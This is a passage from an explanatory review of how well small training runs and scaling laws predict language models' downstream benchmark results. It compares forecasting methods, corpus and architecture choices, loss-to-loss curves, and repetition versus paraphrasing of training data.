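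This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that most tasks are unpredictable. The twelve benchmarks are popular ones that language models are known to improve on, while the 46 tasks included many unusual puzzles. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. Their result shows that accuracy on many standard benchmarks is predictable once models have started to learn the task, but it doesn't help a developer predict when that will happen.

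### One step or two

Krajewski and colleagues compared their law with two versions of the two-step method on their own models:

| Method | Average error in points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Loss, then a straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Loss, then an S-shaped curve | 4.7 | 6.4% |

(They described these as averages over all benchmarks. But the direct law's figures are lower than its twelve-task averages and close to those for the six multiple-choice tasks, so the comparison may cover only those.)

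They blamed the worse results on compounding errors, since a small mistake in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted accuracy. They also wrote that the two-step fits often matched the small models better but still extrapolated worse. In their table, however, the two-step fits were on average less accurate on the small models too, so poor fits may have been part of the problem.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. Predicting accuracy from model size and data in a single step gave average errors of over 30 points, compared with about 4 for two steps. The studies differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Bhagia and colleagues predicted runs with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the ladder's largest model, so a small error in the formula's shape could grow much larger. The ladder's models also varied in their number of tokens per parameter, while the direct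 law held that ratio fixed.

Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to varying amounts of data, using separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points, so a one-step method can work when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same models over a hundredfold increase in compute, where developers would save the most money.

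### Information lost in the average loss

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network. The network takes a model's accuracies from the first 20% of a training run and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. The researchers trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws based on loss.

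In this comparison, the S-shaped laws had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a developer wouldn't know. But they had the disadvantage that Hu and colleagues did not give them the early accuracies of the run they were predicting, which are especially useful for an unfamiliar model. The S-shaped laws' errors were about four times as large on model families that had not been used for fitting as on new runs of familiar models.

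A comparison between three versions of the network says more about the value of loss. The table gives average errors in points on five of the ten main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Early accuracies only | With average probability | With each token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Commonsense QA | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
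| MMLU | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Adding the individual probabilities improved predictions on all ten benchmarks, whereas adding their average, which carries much the same information as the loss, made predictions worse on eight. The individual values can distinguish models with the same average, so this is further evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ways that affect downstream performance. However, the network predicts the later part of a run that has already started, so it doesn't replace a forecast made before training.

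### Forecasts after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

These forecasts are all for models straight after pre-training. Developers now usually fine-tune a model and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Shen, Li and colleagues tested whether pre-training loss predicts performance after these later stages (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026). They used chess because they could control all the data and check every move.

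They pre-trained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move. For four model sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, they applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training. They described the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt as

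$$f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the result at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and depends only on the pre-training loss $L$. The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute, and depends on model size $N$ and the number of pre-training tokens $T$.

Models with lower pre-training loss tended to have better final results, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted results less well after fine-tuning alone. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens.

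The 0.99 correlation should be read with some caution because the models differ widely in size and training, which raises any correlation. It also relies on values from fitted lines, which the researchers extrapolated for runs that stopped before the largest reference amount. The puzzles involve the same game as the pre-training data, so there was little task mismatch to weaken the relationship. The researchers limited this analysis to puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the rates of improvement became unreliable when models had nearly mastered the easy ones.

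They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 14 checkpoints pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Lower loss again predicted better results on mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the decline that Springer and colleagues found in OLMo-1B, because that decline began at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter and the mathematics model was trained on at most 200.

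*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses published scores of many models after fine-tuning and other later training. It estimates how a high percentile of these scores changes with the compute used to pre-train the base model. One in twenty models with a given amount of compute would score above the 95th percentile, for example. Like the upper hull that Abnar and colleagues fitted to image models, a high percentile describes what good training can achieve rather than what a typical developer gets. It depends less on a single exceptional model than a hull does, but it can still be too low if few developers have tried the best methods.

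If the pre-trained model is already chosen, a short trial run can replace the scaling law. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a full fine-tuning run from a description of the dataset and measurements taken during a brief run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its predictions were better than those made by extending the early part of the training curve. The method can help a developer avoid a bad fine-tuning run, but because every run started from the same model, the results can't show which pre-trained model is best to start from.

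## Choosing between datasets and architectures with small runs

A developer choosing between two datasets only needs to know which would produce the better large model. Forecasts that are far too low for both datasets can still rank them correctly, but even small errors can sometimes reverse the ranking.

For each of four invented datasets, the table gives the scores of a large model and a small model trained on it, and a scaling-law forecast of the large model's score.

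| Invented dataset | Large model | Small model | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 61.0% | 39.0% | 59.5% |
| X | 60.0% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| Y | 58.0% | 37.0% | 59.8% |
| Z | 55.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |

*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs that a method puts in the right order. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $y$ the large model's score and $\hat y$ the score used to choose, then

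$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Four datasets make six pairs. The small models reverse W and X but order the other five pairs correctly, for a decision accuracy of 83%. The forecasts reverse that pair and also W and Y, for an accuracy of 67%. The small models are therefore better for choosing between these datasets, even though their scores are about 21 points too low and the forecasts are off by only 1.2 points on average.

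Random guessing scores 50%. The measure counts every mistake equally, whether the two datasets differ by one point or by ten. It also doesn't show whether a method finds the best dataset. Here both methods would choose X, which scores one point below the best one.

### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

Researchers had usually tested a choice of dataset by training one large model on it, which can't show whether a rejected dataset would have been better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on all 25 candidate corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Every size had a budget of 100 tokens per parameter. Some corpora were well-known collections such as C4, and others were variants of these, for example with the code removed, a stricter quality filter, or two collections mixed in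 different proportions.

The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. The researchers counted a corpus as the winner of its pair if its 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, over all three seeds. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the winner in about 80% of pairs. Training one of these smaller models takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Predictions improved with more compute, and a partly trained larger model predicted the winner as well as a fully trained smaller one that used the same compute.

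The researchers compared this simple ranking with eight kinds of scaling law. The standard one was the two-step method from the ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues. Others had fewer constants, left out early checkpoints, or predicted accuracy directly from compute. For the same compute, none of the eight gave better decisions than ranking at a single size.

Ranking corpora at one size assumes that the order stays the same, so it fails whenever one corpus overtakes another between the small size and the large one. A scaling law can in principle predict such a crossing. But the standard law has seven constants, fitted separately for each corpus, and errors from fitting them can easily exceed the difference between two similar corpora. Models of the same size probably share many of their errors, which cancel when the models are compared.

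The comparison spans less than a sevenfold increase in model size, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, while many developers train far larger models. Over a longer range, more corpora could overtake one another, and scaling laws might then do better. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross but couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise.

### Answer probabilities as an early signal

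The better corpus was much easier to predict on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-Easy, small runs predicted it with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. Predictions on HellaSwag needed much more compute than those on ARC-Easy. On BoolQ, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

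Part of the difficulty is that a small model's accuracy can stay near chance while it is already learning something useful. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried ranking the corpora by other measures of the small models' answers, while still judging the large models by accuracy:

- the probability of the correct answer
- the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong
- the correct answer's share of that total
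- the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong one

At small sizes, the first two measures were at least as good as the others on most tasks, and clearly better on five of the ten. With such measures, models trained with 0.01% of the target compute gave decision accuracies above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. That is enough compute to train a model with about 10 million parameters at 100 tokens per parameter. By contrast, ranking by the small models' accuracy was little better than guessing on the programming benchmarks.

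The total probability of the listed answers is useful for choosing a corpus, even though it includes probability on the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as a reason why accuracy is hard to forecast. A model that assigns high probability to all the listed answers was probably trained on text about the subject, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects this exposure. The total is therefore useful even if the small model can't yet tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

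The simple probabilities lose their advantage as models get larger. In the last tenfold increase in compute before the target size, accuracy and the two measures that penalize wrong answers tended to do better than them. On two mathematics benchmarks, no measure predicted which corpus would give higher accuracy, although the probability of the correct answer at small sizes did predict that probability at the large size.

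These differences between tasks depend largely on how far apart the corpora's scores are and how much scores vary between runs on the same corpus. Suppose two corpora's true mean scores differ by 1 point, and individual runs are normally distributed around those means with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run on each corpus then ranks the two correctly 76% of the time. Halving the standard deviation or doubling the difference between the corpora raises this to 92%.

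The ranking of corpora by large-model performance is also noisy. On most tasks, the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora. At 2 points, the worse of two corpora would still have the higher three-run average about 27% of the time if the true difference were 1 point. Some of the 20% of wrong decisions may therefore be errors in the large-model ranking. Wrong decisions may also matter little in practice, because the collection includes several close variants of the same corpus.

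### Loss-to-loss curves

Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by task results. Ranking them by pre-training loss would be simpler, but it works only if a given loss corresponds to the same task results for every corpus. Researchers can check this with a *loss-to-loss curve*, which plots each model checkpoint's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. The horizontal axis might show loss on general web text and the vertical axis loss on the correct answers to a benchmark.

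Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, described such curves with a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, and $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values they can reach after training on a given corpus. The constants $K$ and $\kappa$ set the steepness and shape of the curve.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what moves the curve. They changed parts of the training set-up, retrained the model from scratch, and checked whether its checkpoints still fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from published models. Their biggest architecture change was from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

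They tested every model directly after pre-training, with no fine-tuning. Their downstream measure was the loss on the correct answer, given the question. The table gives average losses for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens:

| Pre-training text | General text, Mamba | General text, Llama | Five tasks, Mamba | Five tasks, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
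| C4 (filtered web pages) | 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted text removed) | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but their task losses differed by 0.74. Switching from Llama to Mamba on the same corpus changed the task loss by at most 0.16. A developer choosing a corpus by loss on general text would have picked the Pile, although FineWeb-Edu gave much better task results.

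Most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from one benchmark. On MMLU's exam questions, the Mamba models had a loss of 2.14 when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 when trained on C4. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday situations, the models trained on C4 had slightly lower losses. The choice of corpus therefore affects which tasks benefit, as well as how useful a given upstream loss is overall.

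Other changes had little effect on the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the tokenizer, the network's depth and width, the length of text it could process at once, the learning rate and its schedule, and the weight decay. *LLMs on the Line* concludes that models trained on the same data to similar losses will have closely matched downstream results, even if their training set-ups differ.

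This is a good rule for common designs, but the evidence doesn't support it for all of them. The optimizer tests covered only two learning rates and two weight decays (0.033 and 0.1), whereas Han and colleagues found a benefit after fine-tuning only with weight decay above 0.1. Some published models were also far from the expected curve. This may be because they used the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them (weight tying), but the researchers did not test this.

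Even in the table, the architectures aren't quite interchangeable. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that corpus, but on ARC-Easy Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. Mamba also did better on ARC-Easy in a slightly smaller pair trained on the same corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the curves much. That seems too strong, because Tay and colleagues found large differences in fine-tuned performance between less common architectures with the same loss. Fine-tuning doesn't explain every exception either, since the Nexus method improved average benchmark scores directly after pre-training at almost the same loss.

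### Ranking by loss when the data stay the same

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use this finding to choose between architectures or training settings with small runs. They recommend comparing pre-training loss, as long as every model trains on the same data. If equal loss means equal capability, the better design reaches a given loss with less compute.

This works even though only 39% of the 46 tasks in the earlier study improved predictably as loss fell. If two designs follow the same curve of task results against loss, the more efficient one can reach any point on that curve, including the best, with less compute.

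When the data change, each corpus can have its own curve, and the rule no longer applies. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to research on models and say that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale results when the data differ. *DataDecide* reports somewhat more encouraging results, since a simple ranking got most pairs right. But that ranking used task results, so the two findings are compatible.

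Their method also depends on careful tuning, because the scaling law fitted to small models was accurate only when they used 256 hyperparameter configurations per size. They tested it on models with up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest size used for fitting. Once the hyperparameters were well tuned, other choices mattered less. Different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, although lowering the learning rate at the end of training greatly improved the predictions.

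Hundreds of runs per size are practical because small runs take very little compute. If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried the method on a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the features at a standard scale. The original design normalizes after adding a layer's output to its input (post-norm), while most later models normalize the input before the layer processes it (pre-norm). With $F$ for the layer's computation, the two designs are

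$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \operatorname{Norm}(x+F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x+F(\operatorname{Norm}(x))$$

The researchers trained both designs, pre-norm and post-norm, at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, choosing the hyperparameters at random. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size. For post-norm, they tried about 512 at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. All these runs together used about as much compute as four or five runs with 1 billion parameters.

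To check that comparing the losses was fair, they first tested whether the search had come close to the best settings, whether tuning became easier with size, and whether pre-norm and post-norm models had the same task accuracy at the same loss. On the tasks they tested, both designs followed the same trend between loss and accuracy. Post-norm was harder to tune at every stage, and pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they trained. They concluded that pre-norm is the better choice, which agrees with standard practice.

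This is a useful demonstration, but the researchers already knew the accepted answer. A stronger test would use the method on an open question and then train large models to check the result. Keel, Chen and Wei's modified post-norm design, may be an exception to ranking by loss, though its one-point lead in average benchmark score could be noise.

### Laws that agree only near the data

The comparison also shows why Lourie and colleagues warn against extending the fitted laws too far. When they fitted a separate loss floor for each design, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both designs to have the same floor. The data were the same in both cases, so the prediction depended on the assumption about the floor.

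An invented example shows how this can happen. At the largest tested size, design A has a loss of 3.00 and a fitted floor of 2.00, while design B has a loss of 3.05 and a fitted floor of 1.80. Suppose the excess over the floor halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. After one such increase, the predicted losses are 2.50 for A and 2.43 for B, so B is now ahead. If B's floor were really 2.00, its predicted loss would be 2.53 and A would still be ahead.

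Small models give little information about the floor because their losses are still far above it. To measure the uncertainty, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but spread apart when extended, and their floors varied widely. The researchers therefore advise against simply choosing the model with the lowest extrapolated loss. They put more weight on how the models compare at the sizes tested and on whether tuning becomes easier as the models grow.

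### Repeated and paraphrased text

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) seems at first to contradict the rule that the data must stay the same. It compares two ways to keep training when a developer has run out of new text. One repeats the original text, and the other has a language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as questions, tables and FAQs. The models had 14 to 600 million parameters.

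Both kinds of run fell on the same curve of task results against validation loss, on average and for each task separately. This included harder tasks, where the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer because accuracy was near chance. The paper concludes that validation loss is enough to predict downstream capability, regardless of the training settings.

This is a much narrower change of data than switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu. All the text came from one corpus, Dolma-3, and every paraphrase was based on a document in the model's original training set. The paraphrases changed the wording and format but added few new facts or subjects. The researchers measured every loss on held-out text from the same corpus. The result is therefore consistent with the fixed-data rule and doesn't justify comparing unrelated corpora by loss.

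This extends the rule a little, because training on text rewritten as questions and answers could have made models better at answering questions than their loss on ordinary documents would predict, and the plots show no clear sign of this. But the models differ more than fortyfold in size, and a gap of a point or two would be hard to see over such a wide range.

Choices between similar models are less certain even when the corpus is the same. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gives results for eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model, all trained on the same 75 million tokens. Two of the 28 possible pairs tied on average accuracy. In 19 of the other 26, the model with the lower loss had the higher average accuracy, a decision accuracy of 73%. Without the baseline, decision accuracy falls to 63% (12 of 19 pairs). Benchmark noise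 could account for many of the reversals, since one of the five tests, COPA, has only 100 questions.

Validation loss can also be a fair measure at every size and still favour different options at different sizes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* estimates how much new text the extra training is worth by adding one term to the usual law for loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}$$

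Here $D'$ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, in addition to the $D$ original ones. The factor $\eta$ is the value of one such token compared with a new one, and it falls as $D'$ grows. The total benefit therefore has a ceiling, however long training continues. For 20 original tokens per parameter, the paper's fitted constants give roughly these ceilings, as multiples of the original corpus:

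| Model size | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million parameters | 4 | 0.7 |

At this ratio, the paper finds a clear advantage for paraphrasing below about 50 million parameters and for repetition above about 190 million. A developer who compared the two methods only at 30 million parameters would therefore choose paraphrasing, even though repetition works better at 600 million.
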